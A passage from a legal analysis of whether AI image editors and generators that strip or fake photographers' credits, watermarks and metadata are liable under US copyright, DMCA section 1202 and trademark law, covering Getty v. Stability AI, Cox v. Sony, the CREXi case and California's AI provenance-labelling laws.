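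She can therefore allege, as the programmers did not, that a particular copy of her photograph had CMI on it when it entered the tool and that the file that came out had less of it or none. The upload record would be direct evidence, and the close resemblance between the pictures would be circumstantial evidence, which the judges said they would still accept. If the editor supports Content Credentials, its own record may also help her, because a credential that begins with "opened" and lists her picture as the parent is hard to reconcile with a claim that the tool made a new work from nothing.

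Whether that is enough may depend on how the tool carries out the edit.

### If the tool repaints only part of the picture

Suppose the user asks only for the extension to the right, and the tool joins the new strip to the original pixels. If the photograph was 6,000 pixels wide and the strip adds 1,500, the original pixels make up 80% of the finished picture. Her visible name and watermark survive in that part, but the tool drops the text fields and the credential.

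The photographer's argument is strong here. Four fifths of the output matches her photograph pixel for pixel, at least before the tool compresses it for saving. Even on the Authors Alliance's narrower reading, this looks like a large excerpt that has lost its CMI. She doesn't need a court to decide anything new about generative AI, because the tool treats the original part of the picture much as Ice Portal's software treated hotel photographs.

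The company can argue that the extended harbour image is a derivative work, and that the Ninth Circuit held the absence of CMI from a derivative work to be insufficient. But under that ruling, a plaintiff who alleges facts showing the removal can still succeed, and the photographer has such facts.

The other defence is that the software never touched the text fields, since it read the pixels, wrote a new file, and left the uploaded file unchanged. This would be a surprising defence, because attribution is very often lost online when someone copies a picture without it. BuzzFeed was liable over Gregory Mango's photograph even though its journalist left the *New York Post*'s page and credit intact. The journalist had also supplied a false credit, but it is difficult to see why a court would require damage to the original file before recognising a removal.

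If the user selects the corner of the picture and asks the tool to erase the name, the case that the tool removes a mark is even stronger. The model repaints a small area of a copy that otherwise stays the same, much like painting over a signature. Whether the user or the company is responsible is a separate issue.

The photographer would probably persuade a court on this element for a masked edit. She would then have to prove what the company knew, which Elias and McGucken failed to do.

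### If the model generates the whole picture again

The company's position improves if the tool returns an entirely new picture, as a diffusion editor may do even when the user asks only for a brighter sky. The company could then argue that the editor, like Copilot, produces a new work, and that nothing removed her name from that work because it never contained it.

*GitHub* supports that argument. The programmers alleged nearly verbatim output and lost, which suggests that how a tool produces its output can matter more than how closely the output resembles the original. A company could add that, under the opposite rule, every AI picture loosely based on a photograph could violate the DMCA. If a user asks for a watercolour inspired by the harbour picture, few people would call the result a copy with the name removed.

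The photographer would answer that the method shouldn't decide the case when the instruction was to keep the picture and change the light. The user uploaded her photograph and received a version that can replace it in any shop. Copyright law does not require a copy to share any physical part with the original, so a photograph or careful drawing of a print is a copy of it. If a company could avoid section 1202 by repainting every pixel, a tool that preserved most of the photograph would carry more legal risk than one that preserved none of it, which would be an odd incentive.

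Her second argument does not depend on how courts classify the output. Before the model generates anything, the software unpacks the uploaded file and sets aside its text fields and credential, which arguably leaves a copy of her photograph without its CMI. This is close to the input theory, applied to an upload instead of a training set. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on that theory.

Much would depend on how long the stripped copy lasts. Under the Copyright Act, a copy must be stable enough to last for more than a "transitory duration". A grid of colour values that exists for a second in a computer's memory might not qualify, but a file that the service keeps would. The forum report about a signed PNG in ChatGPT suggests that at least one service may store such a copy.

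The company could reply that nobody outside it receives this intermediate copy. That would matter for a distribution claim, but the ban on removing CMI does not require distribution. The photographer would still have to show that the removal was linked to infringement, and a stripped file that never left the server would be weak evidence of that link. She would do better to present the two steps together, since the finished file lacks her name because it was removed at the start.

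The result may also differ between marks. The argument about unpacking the file works for the text fields and the credential, but not for her invisible watermark and the name in the corner, because those are still in the pixels when the model receives them. For those two, she has to persuade the court that repainting a marked picture removes the mark. A judge might accept that more readily if the model brightened the harbour picture than if it turned it into a watercolour.

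The company's argument is weakest if the model tries to redraw the name and gets it wrong. The output then carries a recognisable version of her mark, so the company can hardly argue that the new picture never contained it. It is also easier to call a misspelled name "altered" than to call a missing one "removed".

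## Getty Images v. Stability AI in California: distorted watermarks and the intent to aid infringement

A misspelled name in an edited picture usually starts as a real name that the model failed to copy. Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, has instead sometimes put a rough imitation of the Getty Images watermark on new pictures that never had one. Because there was no watermark to remove, Getty sued over false copyright management information (CMI), which requires showing that Stability AI intended to help or hide infringement. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Getty had not alleged facts pointing to that intent, but she let its other claims go ahead.

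### What Getty alleges

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Each picture on its websites carries a watermark with a Getty brand and the picture's credit, partly to discourage unpaid use. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Stability AI copied at least 12 million of these pictures, with their captions and metadata, to train the original Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German organisation, had compiled more than five billion links to online images, each paired with a text description. Getty found over 12 million links to its own pictures among them and alleges that Stability AI's staff followed the links and downloaded the files. Its copyright claim covers 25,647 of the pictures.

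The complaint gives several examples of watermarked output. In December 2022 a user of the social network Mastodon wanted a drawing of the northern lights and got only night-time photographs with Getty watermarks. In March 2023 a Reddit user who had requested a photo of two girls hugging posted the result with the comment "I didn't ask for that". In December 2024 the website Photutorial found that the watermark was still very easy to reproduce.

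These examples show that the problem continued for about two years, but not how often it happened. Getty calls it common, while Stability AI's lawyers describe "limited one-off instances". The users Getty quotes had all typed text prompts. Stability AI also offers tools that start from an uploaded picture, as an AI editor does, but Getty does not identify any of its watermark examples as an edit.

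Getty also alleges that Stability AI knowingly removed watermarks from some pictures while copying them, and it asks the court to forbid further removals. However, none of its seven claims is for removal under section 1202(b). Its only CMI claim, and the one the judge considered, is for false information under section 1202(a). *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case page on the site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, attributes that claim's failure to a lack of allegations of "intentional removal", which confuses false information claims with removal claims.

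### From Delaware to San Francisco

Getty first sued in Delaware on 3 February 2023. The Fashion Law's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* lists an amended complaint in March and a motion to dismiss from Stability AI in May. Stability AI disputed the Delaware court's jurisdiction over its British company and asked for a transfer to California, but did not argue at that stage that the watermarks were lawful. Getty filed a further amended complaint in July 2024, according to Law360's *Getty Images Says Stability Stole For AI At 'Staggering Scale'* (2024).

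The Delaware judge had not ruled on the transfer when Getty dropped the case on 14 August 2025 and filed a new one in the Northern District of California the same day. The Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* notes that Getty had earlier resisted moving to that court. The two sides had spent two and a half years arguing over where to hold the case. Getty had also sued in London, where the High Court of Justice found limited trademark infringement in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025).

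In October 2025 Stability AI asked the California court to dismiss six of the seven claims, all except the copyright claim. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) lists the copyright claim among those the judge found sufficient, but she did not have to rule on it because Stability had not challenged it.

### The two sides on intent

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2025), Stability AI argued that Getty had merely asserted that the company knew about the watermarks. It added that it had no reason to want them, that it had never urged users to make pictures bearing Getty's name, and that a garbled Getty watermark would be "an especially clumsy vehicle" for hiding the copying of Getty's own photographs.

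Stability AI's lawyers blamed the distorted watermarks on an accident of training. They cited Getty's allegation in its complaint that the company's models were prone to "overfitting", in which a model trains for too long on the same or similar pictures and memorises some of them. The lawyers also pointed out that Getty had defeated Zuma's claim over wrong credits by showing that an automatic process had added them.

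Getty Images (2025) replied that federal procedure allows a plaintiff to allege knowledge and intent in general terms. It argued that the Zuma case was different because Stability AI knew about the watermarks and because the Zuma judge had a full factual record. Getty relied mainly on timing. It had complained about the watermarks in its first lawsuit, but two of its examples dated from after that suit, and Stability AI had kept developing its models without removing Getty's pictures from the training data.

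Getty argued that the false marks aided infringement by helping Stability AI's own copying during training and by accompanying outputs that resembled Getty's photographs.

The training argument is difficult to follow, because Stability AI has to copy the photographs before the model can produce a watermark. If anything, the watermark reveals the copying, and Getty cites it as evidence that the company used its pictures. Getty relied on *Kadrey*, the authors' suit against Meta, but Meta's alleged motive was to keep its model from revealing its training data.

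Getty itself weakened the output argument. In written answers to the judge's questions, Getty Images (2026) explained that its false-information claim was about Getty watermarks on different pictures, not on near-copies of its photographs. But if a picture does not infringe Getty's copyright, a false watermark on it cannot hide infringement in that picture. That left Getty relying mostly on the training argument.

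Stability AI's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2025) called the overfitting allegation the biggest obstacle to Getty's extra claims. Getty answered that this allegation explained only why the model sometimes reproduced whole training pictures, and that the reason it put watermarks on other pictures was a question for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

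Getty's reading fits the paragraph on overfitting, which is about memorising individual images. But two paragraphs later Getty quotes the Mastodon user, who wrote that Stable Diffusion "overfits a bit" on northern lights and that the Getty watermarks were the result. A reader could easily conclude that Getty was explaining both problems the same way.

### Judge Thompson's order

On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). She quoted the standard from *McGucken*, which requires both knowledge and intent.

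She found that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge, citing a paragraph in which Getty says Stability AI is "well aware" of the distorted watermarks but has not done enough to prevent them. This was a fairly low bar, since Getty made that allegation on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for facts they cannot yet prove.

The judge dismissed the claim because Getty had not adequately alleged intent. She found no allegation that Stability AI had used the false watermarks to help or hide infringement, and Getty appeared to her to concede that they were "incidental byproducts" of overfitting or memorisation during training. She gave Getty until 7 May to try again.

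The judge contrasted the case with *Splunk v. Cribl*, in which Judge William Alsup of the same court allowed a claim to proceed in 2023. The software company Splunk alleged that someone had copied its source code without permission and then added CMI naming himself as the owner. Stability AI's lawyers noted that this person had also added licence terms.

Both rulings came before the parties had gathered evidence, so the difference lies in what the plaintiffs alleged. A copier who puts his own name on someone else's code has an obvious reason, since people will think the code is his. The watermark in Getty's case names the company whose pictures were copied. It could mislead the public about who made the new image, but it does not help the alleged copier pass as the owner.

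### Why the removal cases did not help

Getty had also cited *Mango*, in which a journalist replaced a photographer's credit, and the March 2025 ruling that let the claim against Meta survive. Judge Thompson distinguished both because they concern section 1202(b), which "requires a different intent analysis". Before the hearing, she had asked the parties about the two subsections. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images, Stability AI answer question from Judge Thompson* (2026) suggests the confusion may arise because courts use "double scienter" for both.

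Getty's evidence about timing would better suit the looser test for civil removal claims. A company that keeps releasing the same kind of model after being sued over its watermarks has some reason to know what will happen. But section 1202(a) requires intent, and knowing that a side effect will occur is different from intending it to serve a purpose. The judge used the phrase "specific intent" even though Getty objected that it was only shorthand for the statute's wording and added no further requirement.

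Getty could try a removal claim based on its allegation that Stability AI took watermarks off some training pictures. The mental-state requirement would be easier to meet, and the Ninth Circuit left claims about training data open in *GitHub*. Getty would need facts about which pictures lost their watermarks and how, and it might still lose if the court held that the training was fair use, as happened in the case against Meta.

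A model trained on watermarked pictures may learn to add the watermark to its own output, but developers who remove the watermarks before training may face a legal claim for removing them. Developers can avoid both risks by licensing copies without watermarks or leaving the watermarked pictures out.

### The trademark route

Getty's trademark claims survived because they depend mainly on what the public might believe. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, Getty must show that the use of its mark is likely to confuse consumers. Getty does not have to prove the defendant's intent, though intent can count as evidence of confusion. Stability AI argued that its customers pay before they see a picture, so a watermark cannot influence the purchase, and that the Reddit user was surprised by the mark rather than misled. Judge Thompson thought people who saw the mark "might be confused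 to some extent", which was enough at this stage.

She also let two claims for dilution proceed, meaning harm to a famous mark even when nobody is confused. Getty had alleged that its websites received 2.8 billion searches a year and that it had more than 708,000 customers in the previous year, and it owns eight registered trademarks. She let the claim under California's unfair competition law proceed too, partly because it rests on the same trademark allegations.

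Stability AI raised an objection that matters for AI editors, based on *Dastar* (2003). In that case, the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue under the Lanham Act when someone uses their creative work without credit, which lawyers call "reverse passing off". Judge Thompson held that Getty was alleging ordinary passing off, in which a seller puts another company's name on its own goods. Getty had cited a November 2025 New York ruling that let publishers sue the AI company Cohere over their trademarks appearing on text they had not written.

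A false mark may therefore be easier to challenge under trademark law than under section 1202. The damages can also be larger, since Getty asks for up to $2 million per counterfeit mark, versus at most $25,000 per false-CMI violation.

Trademark law would help Getty more than the harbour photographer. If an AI editor put her studio's name on a stranger's picture, she might have a claim even without a registered trademark, provided customers recognised the name as a brand. Few photographers are famous enough for a dilution claim. If the editor replaced her name with its own, *Dastar* would probably block her claim, because she would be complaining that someone had used her work without credit. Trademark law therefore gives photographers little protection against having their names replaced, which is one of the more likely results of an AI edit.

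### How much the order settles

Because this was a motion to dismiss, Judge Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged that Stability AI knew about the watermarks, not that it did know. She also did not decide why Stable Diffusion produces them, but relied on her reading of Getty's own explanation, which testimony from engineers might contradict.

She also treated the distorted watermark as false CMI, which Getty noted Stability AI had not contested. Stability AI could still contest it later, for instance by arguing that a few smeared letters do not identify anyone. The order does not bind other judges, though they may find its reading of "intent" persuasive.

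Public coverage doesn't make clear whether Getty amended the claim by 7 May. In mid-June, the last article listed on Law360's page for *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al* was a report on the ruling, and in mid-July the case page on Chat GPT Is Eating the World had no later post. This is weak evidence that Getty abandoned the claim, because an amended complaint might not attract much attention.

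The rest of the case was moving towards trial. The parties had until 18 September 2026 to gather evidence and chose retired judge Louis Meisinger as mediator. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), they had to finish mediation by 19 October, and in July 2027 the judge will hear motions that could end the case without a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) sets a 14-day jury trial for 18 January 2028. If Getty's lawyers found internal messages about the watermarks, they could ask permission to revive the claim, though judges become less willing to allow this as trial approaches.

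### When an editing feature adds the wrong credit

Stability AI's reply brief is a useful guide to the facts that can support intent. Its lawyers reviewed the false-information cases Getty had cited and argued that in each, the defendant had deliberately put its own credit on someone else's material. One defendant had replaced the copyright header in source code with his employer's name. Another had added its own logos and bylines to photographs.

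Suppose an AI editor fills in the copyright field of every finished file with the account holder's name. The notice will usually be accurate, because many people edit their own pictures, but it will be false when a stranger uploads the harbour photograph. If the software had read the photographer's notice before overwriting it, she would have some evidence that the company knew the new notice was false, though courts have not decided whether a company knows what its software has read.

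She would still need evidence of why the company designed the feature this way. Useful evidence might include:

- internal messages showing that the team replaced names so that photographers would find fewer copies
- advertising that promised customers their edited pictures would pass as their own work
- code that added the customer's name only when the upload already carried someone else's
- a decision to keep the customer's name on a particular picture after the photographer had proved it was hers

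Without evidence of that kind, the company could say it was saving customers typing. If its engineers merely knew about the wrong names and did not fix them, the photographer would be in much the same position as Getty. Her complaint should also avoid offering an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the model, unless she has evidence that the company exploited the fault.

A photographer would have two advantages over Getty if a stranger used an AI editor on her picture and it replaced her credit with a false name. The edited picture is a version of her photograph, so if the stranger had no licence, the false name would conceal an infringement. Because the editor removed a real credit, she could also bring a removal claim, which has the easier "reasonable grounds to know" test. Getty could not do this for Stable Diffusion's new pictures, because they never had a genuine credit.

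## Who is liable when a user asks the tool to take a mark off

When someone tells an AI editor to erase the harbour photographer's name, the user gives the instruction and the company's model draws the new picture. In the suit Getty brought in London, the High Court held Stability AI, and not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for some Getty watermarks on pictures from its own services, but that was a ruling on British trademark law. No American court appears to have decided who does the removing under section 1202 when an AI editor acts on a request. The answer may differ between three cases:

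- A user uploads the harbour photograph to a general editor and types "remove the name in the corner".
- Another user asks the same editor to brighten the sky, and the result lacks the photographer's name, text fields and watermark.
- A third user uploads the photograph to a website that does nothing except remove watermarks, and clicks a button.

### Who "intentionally" removes the name

The user clearly meant to remove the photographer's name. But she may never find him, and he may have no money, so her lawyer will also consider suing the company that runs the tool.

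Software has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the question is what the people who built and run it intended. Nobody at the company had heard of the harbour photograph, but the company chose to offer a model that removes whatever a user points to, and its staff may have discussed whether the model should refuse to remove credits. Courts have not yet decided whether such a general decision counts as intentionally removing one photographer's name. Shutterstock admitted stripping metadata from every upload, and the Second Circuit decided the case on what else the company knew.

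If a user only asked for a brighter sky, the fact that nobody meant to remove provenance information may not be a complete defense, judging from the Sixth Circuit's *Gordon v. Nextel Communications* (2003). The case concerned a television commercial set in a dentist's chair. The production company's art director rented a poster of dental illustrations, then scanned and enlarged part of it as set decoration, leaving out the artist's copyright information. He testified that nobody had meant to remove it. The court noted that he admitted removing it and that nothing suggested an accident.

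On that reasoning, a person can remove CMI intentionally while pursuing some other aim. But the art director could presumably see what he was leaving out, whereas a user who brightens a sky can't see the text fields or the invisible watermark, and the company's engineers may not know the watermark exists. The reasoning fits the text fields best, because engineers usually know their code discards them.

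The operators of the watermark-removal website designed their software to take the mark off every picture, so they cannot call the removal a side effect. They can still argue that they did not know whether a customer owned the picture. A photographer who has lost her unmarked original, for example, may lawfully remove her own name from a copy.

### Does the user or the company do the act?

Ordinary infringement cases raise a similar problem, and there courts hold a company directly liable only if it engaged in "volitional conduct". Despite the name, this is a test of causation, not intent. Judges often use the example of a copy shop, which is not directly liable for what customers copy on its machines but can be if its staff make the copies.

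The closest decision to the watermark cases is the Central District of California's *CoStar Group, Inc. v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange Inc.* (2025). CoStar, which photographs commercial buildings and puts its logo on the pictures, accused a rival listings site, CREXi, of copying 48,756 of them. CREXi's customers had uploaded some of the pictures. CREXi's employees and outside contractors had added others while building listings, sometimes taking photographs from CoStar's site and cropping out the logo.

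CREXi argued that it had added these pictures only at its customers' direction. The judge called that irrelevant, because the test was who operated the copying system, and CREXi's people did. The contractors were also CREXi's agents, at least until CoStar sued, since CREXi supervised them and had told them to remove the logo. For the pictures that customers had uploaded, the judge left for trial whether CREXi's quality checks had caused any of the copying.

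The company behind an AI editor would compare its service to a self-service photocopier, because the user chooses the picture and the change, and the software carries out the request automatically. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in 2019 when it found that the property site Zillow had not directly infringed copyright in photographs that its data suppliers had selected and uploaded.

The photographer would answer that a photocopier can't work out where the letters end, invent the water behind them, or decline the job, so typing a request is more like handing the picture to a retoucher. The retoucher comparison describes the work better, but the case law favours the company for now. The CREXi judge stressed that the listings were built manually, and the earlier rulings she followed also involved employees at some step.

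According to INTA, the International Trademark Association, Baidu defended its AI video tool DuJia as a neutral editing platform, but a Chinese court held that the tool's output directly infringed Tencent's copyright. However, Tencent complained that DuJia supplied users with snippets of Tencent's video, whereas a tool that edits uploads works on material the user provides.

Whether the volition requirement applies to section 1202 is also untested. The CREXi judge applied it only to infringement and considered intent and knowledge for the removal claims. Written instructions to crop out the logo did not settle those claims. The judge ruled for CREXi on pictures uploaded before 19 June 2017, because CoStar had not yet used the logo to show ownership. For later pictures, the evidence conflicted. CoStar's software had sometimes marked pictures that CoStar did not own, and some CREXi employees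 regarded the logo as branding, but other evidence suggested CREXi knew that cropping it out might raise copyright problems.

### Contributory liability after *Cox v. Sony*

If the user infringed, the photographer can try to hold the company liable for that infringement too. Lawyers call this secondary liability. It is contributory if the company meant its service to be used for infringement, and vicarious if the company could have controlled the infringement and profited from it.

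On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

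The justices reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it, or that the service was "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Video recorders did not count as tailored to infringement in 1984 because people could lawfully tape programmes to watch later. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe and does too little about it.

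Because a general image editor clearly has lawful uses, a letter telling its maker that customers are stripping names from stolen photographs would no longer support a contributory claim by itself, however many examples the photographer attached. *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, from the law firm Knobbe Martens, also discusses potential implications for generative AI services.

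*Cox* involved an internet provider, which can tell which account someone used but cannot directly control what people do with the connection. An AI editing company, by contrast, receives the photograph, processes the instruction and produces the output. The test for contributory liability is the same, but it is easier to argue that the company itself did the copying or removing.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other theories of liability without good reason. She would have considered whether Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers. That requires an intent to help, which a court can sometimes infer from very specific knowledge. She objected that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy.

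The equivalent for an AI image editor is a user who types that he wants an agency's mark removed so he doesn't have to buy a licence. On Sotomayor's approach, completing that request might be evidence that the company intended to help him, if it can be said to know what its software has processed. Under the majority's rule, completing the request probably would not count as inducement.

### Vicarious liability, and liability for someone else's removal

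In *Cox*, the Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious liability claim, which the appeals court had rejected because Cox earned no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement. An image editor that charges a flat monthly fee could use the same defence, but it would be harder for a website that charges for each watermark it removes.

All of this concerns copyright infringement, and removing CMI is a separate wrong. In *Gordon*, a production company removed the artist's notice. The Sixth Circuit held that the phone company Nextel and its advertising agency might be vicariously liable for the removal, even if they did not know about it, if they had the right and ability to supervise the production company and a direct financial interest. They won anyway, because the production company believed the poster was cleared for television, so none of the companies had reason to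 know that leaving out the notice would aid infringement.

*Gordon* is the only known appeals court ruling on this point, and no court seems to have revisited it since *Cox*. It binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Elsewhere, a company could argue that *Cox* undermines *Gordon*. The justices reasoned that Congress ordinarily says so when it wants secondary liability, and they were "loath to expand" it beyond their precedents, none of which involved section 1202.

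The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* includes a clause in section 1201 saying that the rules on digital locks neither enlarge nor diminish vicarious or contributory liability "for copyright infringement". The clause doesn't cover section 1202 or the removal of copyright management information (CMI), so it doesn't settle who is liable when a user asks the tool to remove a mark. The photographer's best argument for vicarious liability is that it grew out of the ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions, which is much older than copyright's special doctrines. That argument would not help a contributory claim, which looks difficult after *Cox*.

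Secondary liability also requires a primary violation. In the brightening case, the user probably lacked the required intent, so he may not have broken the law. If he didn't, the photographer would have to show that the company itself did.

A direct claim also helps the plaintiff because the "reasonable grounds to know" test for removal claims is easier to meet than the intent *Cox* requires. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to describe the company, not the user, as the one who removes the mark. Judges may resist if they see this as a way around *Cox*. In *GitHub*, the Ninth Circuit was already unwilling to let plaintiffs turn ordinary infringement claims into DMCA claims.

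### Why a dedicated remover is more exposed

The watermark-removal website would probably pass the *Cox* test for tailoring. People can lawfully use it to take date stamps off family pictures, or to remove watermarks from photographs with the owners' permission. One substantial lawful use is enough, even if most customers use the site unlawfully.

Inducement is the greater risk, and it depends on how the site presents itself. A site risks liability if its home page shows a stock agency's preview with the lettering removed and promises that customers will never need a licence again. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury could hold the makers of Grokster, a file-sharing program, liable because of that kind of marketing. An otherwise identical site that shows an old family photograph with the date stamp removed gives a photographer much less evidence of inducement. A general editor could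 also lose its advantage through its marketing, for example by publishing a tutorial on removing the marks from agency previews.

The dedicated remover is also easier to sue directly. Every removal is deliberate, so the only serious dispute would be over what its owners knew about infringement. If its business depends on removing marks from agency previews, they would have trouble denying that they had reasonable grounds to know about it.

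Liability also depends on where the software runs. A website removes each mark on its own servers, but a company that sells a program for customers to run on their own computers, or publishes a model for them to download, does nothing when a customer removes a mark. Section 1202 does not ban removal tools, so to hold that company liable the photographer would have to rely on secondary liability, with the doubts *Cox* raises.

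### What plaintiffs have sued over

Searches found no lawsuit against a watermark-removal service, or against the maker of a general AI editor for stripping attribution from a user's upload. Some may exist, since small cases often settle without publicity. Many removal sites are probably also hard to sue because their owners are anonymous or abroad.

The closest lawsuits concern platforms or training data. In *Harrington v. Pinterest, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2021), photographer Blaine Harrington III accused Pinterest of contributory infringement and of violating section 1202(b). The judge granted Pinterest's motion to dismiss both claims.

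The complaint in *Beaulier v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026), filed the day after *Cox*, concerns three-dimensional models that artists share online, often on condition that users credit them. Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist, alleges that Microsoft stripped the artists' names and licence terms from hundreds of thousands of these models while training its TRELLIS system, and that it released a dataset of about 500,000 models without that information. Beaulier accuses Microsoft itself of removing the information, so he does not need a theory of secondary liability.

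Beaulier's complaint alleges "removal or failure to preserve" attribution. The words "failure to preserve" would suit a lawsuit over an AI editor that loses marks by default, but the *GitHub* ruling, which binds the Seattle court hearing his case, has made them harder to rely on. Beaulier can answer that Microsoft started with existing files that carried the attribution.

### The safe harbour in section 512

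Section 512 of the copyright code protects online services from paying damages for some infringements by their users. Its most relevant part covers material a service stores "at the direction of a user". To qualify, a service that learns of specific infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, must remove the material promptly. It must also not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

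Every service that wants this protection must also have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, and it must not interfere with "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. Stripping a photographer's name might not count as such interference, because the definition of these measures is narrow. Copyright owners and service providers must have developed the measure by broad consensus, in an open process that spans several industries. It must also be available on reasonable terms and impose no substantial costs on services.

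McGucken argued that Shutterstock had broken this condition by deleting his metadata. His only evidence was an expert's statement that photographers rely on metadata to organise and track their work. The Second Circuit found that this did not show any consensus or any process that could have produced one. Similarly, neither side in the CoStar case gave the Central District of California evidence on whether watermarks such as CoStar's logo qualify.

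Another photographer could have a stronger case with Content Credentials, because a large coalition writes the C2PA standard they use. Whether that amounts to a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers is untested. If a court found that it did, a company that stripped credentials could lose its protection against infringement claims, but it would not automatically have violated section 1202.

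The CREXi ruling suggests another way to lose the safe harbour. A company cannot claim to have a working policy on infringers if it prevents copyright owners from sending notices. The judge thought cropping out CoStar's logo had arguably done this, if the logo identified CoStar as the owner, because CoStar would have had more trouble finding its pictures. She left the point for trial. The argument would apply to an AI editor with a public gallery, and it doesn't require proof that anything is a standard technical measure.

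An AI editor might not qualify for the storage safe harbour. Courts accept that storage includes automatic steps such as converting a file's format, but replacing a name in a picture with newly generated imagery goes well beyond that. A gallery where users post their finished pictures fits the safe harbour better, unless employees choose what appears. The Second Circuit held that a service loses protection if its reviewers apply their own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgment case by case. It sent Shutterstock's case back to the lower court to decide that question, because the company accepted about 93% of submissions but let reviewers make exceptions for unusual shots.

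The safe harbour probably gives no protection against a removal claim, because the statute limits liability "for infringement of copyright" and section 1202 creates a different kind of violation. Neither the Shutterstock ruling nor the CREXi ruling decided this, and the Second Circuit considered the safe harbour only for McGucken's infringement claims.

### Evidence that would help or hurt a company

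A notice is most useful when it identifies a particular picture. An earlier lawsuit involved one of the contributors who had uploaded McGucken's photographs, but it concerned another artist's work and did not show that Shutterstock knew about McGucken's. CoStar sent CREXi no formal takedown notice before June 2023, nearly three years after it sued, and the judge noted that this had deprived CoStar of the most powerful evidence of knowledge. For a claim of contributory infringement, even many specific notices now prove little unless the defendant induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

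Terms of use that forbid infringement mainly help a company defend against a claim that it induced infringement. Cox's contract banned infringement, and the justices also cited its warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that Cox had discouraged it. Such terms are a weaker defence against a claim that the company itself removed the mark, because they do not stop the model from erasing the name. A user's promise that he owns every picture he uploads would help more, because it gives the company some reason to think the removal is authorised.

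A refusal policy can help either side in a lawsuit. If an editor declines to remove agency watermarks, its maker can use the policy to show that it did not want that business. But the policy also shows that the company can recognise such requests and stop them, which bears on the "right and ability" to control that both vicarious liability and the safe harbour depend on. If the company later switched off the refusals, the photographer's lawyers would ask why. Having no refusal policy is not enough to make a company contributorily liable, since the Supreme Court has long held that a failure to prevent infringement does not prove intent.

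Internal messages can matter more than published policy. Electron Libre's *Anthropic is making its mark after removing the creators’ branding* reports that publishers suing Anthropic over its training data rely on such messages. The publishers allege that executives compared tools for cleaning text and rejected one that left in "useless junk", including a rights holder's name and a 2019 copyright notice. The allegation concerns text and no court has tested it, but similar messages about an image editor would be strong evidence that its maker wanted the names removed.

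Logs of uploads, prompts and outputs would show what the user asked for, whether the uploaded file carried the photographer's name, and what the tool returned. In the brightening case, they could clear the user and leave the company to explain why the name was lost. Together, the logs could also show what people use a removal feature for. The owners of a removal site could hardly say they had no reason to expect infringement if 900 of 1,000 sampled requests involved agency previews, but they would have a good defence if 900 involved date stamps. A company that keeps no logs gives up that defence, but also leaves the photographer with little way to prove which tool processed her picture.

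## Laws that require provenance marks to be added or kept

A photographer who sues under section 1202 has to connect the removal of her name to an infringement, and most plaintiffs who sued over automatic software could not. Several governments have since written rules that require companies to mark what their AI systems produce, or to leave certain marks in place, whether or not anyone has infringed a copyright.

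Legislators wrote most of these rules because of deepfakes, fraud and political disinformation. *SB 1000* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's plan as labeling everything AI makes as fake, labeling much of what cameras record as real, and showing both labels prominently online. The plan does not cover photographers' credits.

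### What an AI editor must add in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, sites that host downloadable AI models, and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1000 and AB 2713, which rewrote much of the Act. SB 1000 took effect immediately, so guidance from before October 2026 is likely to be wrong in places.

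The original Act covered only companies whose AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces in full, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. The maker of a small photo editor now has the same basic duties as OpenAI. The bill's narrow exemptions cover video games without user-made content and, until 2029, systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for disabled people.

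Every covered company must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system produces, to the extent that this is technically feasible. The disclosure has to convey, directly or through a permanent link:

- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and it must follow or work with widely recognised industry standards. The standards requirement closes a gap in the earlier laws. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, explained in the committee analysis that platforms had to read a mark only if it followed such standards, while AI companies could use marks that did not.

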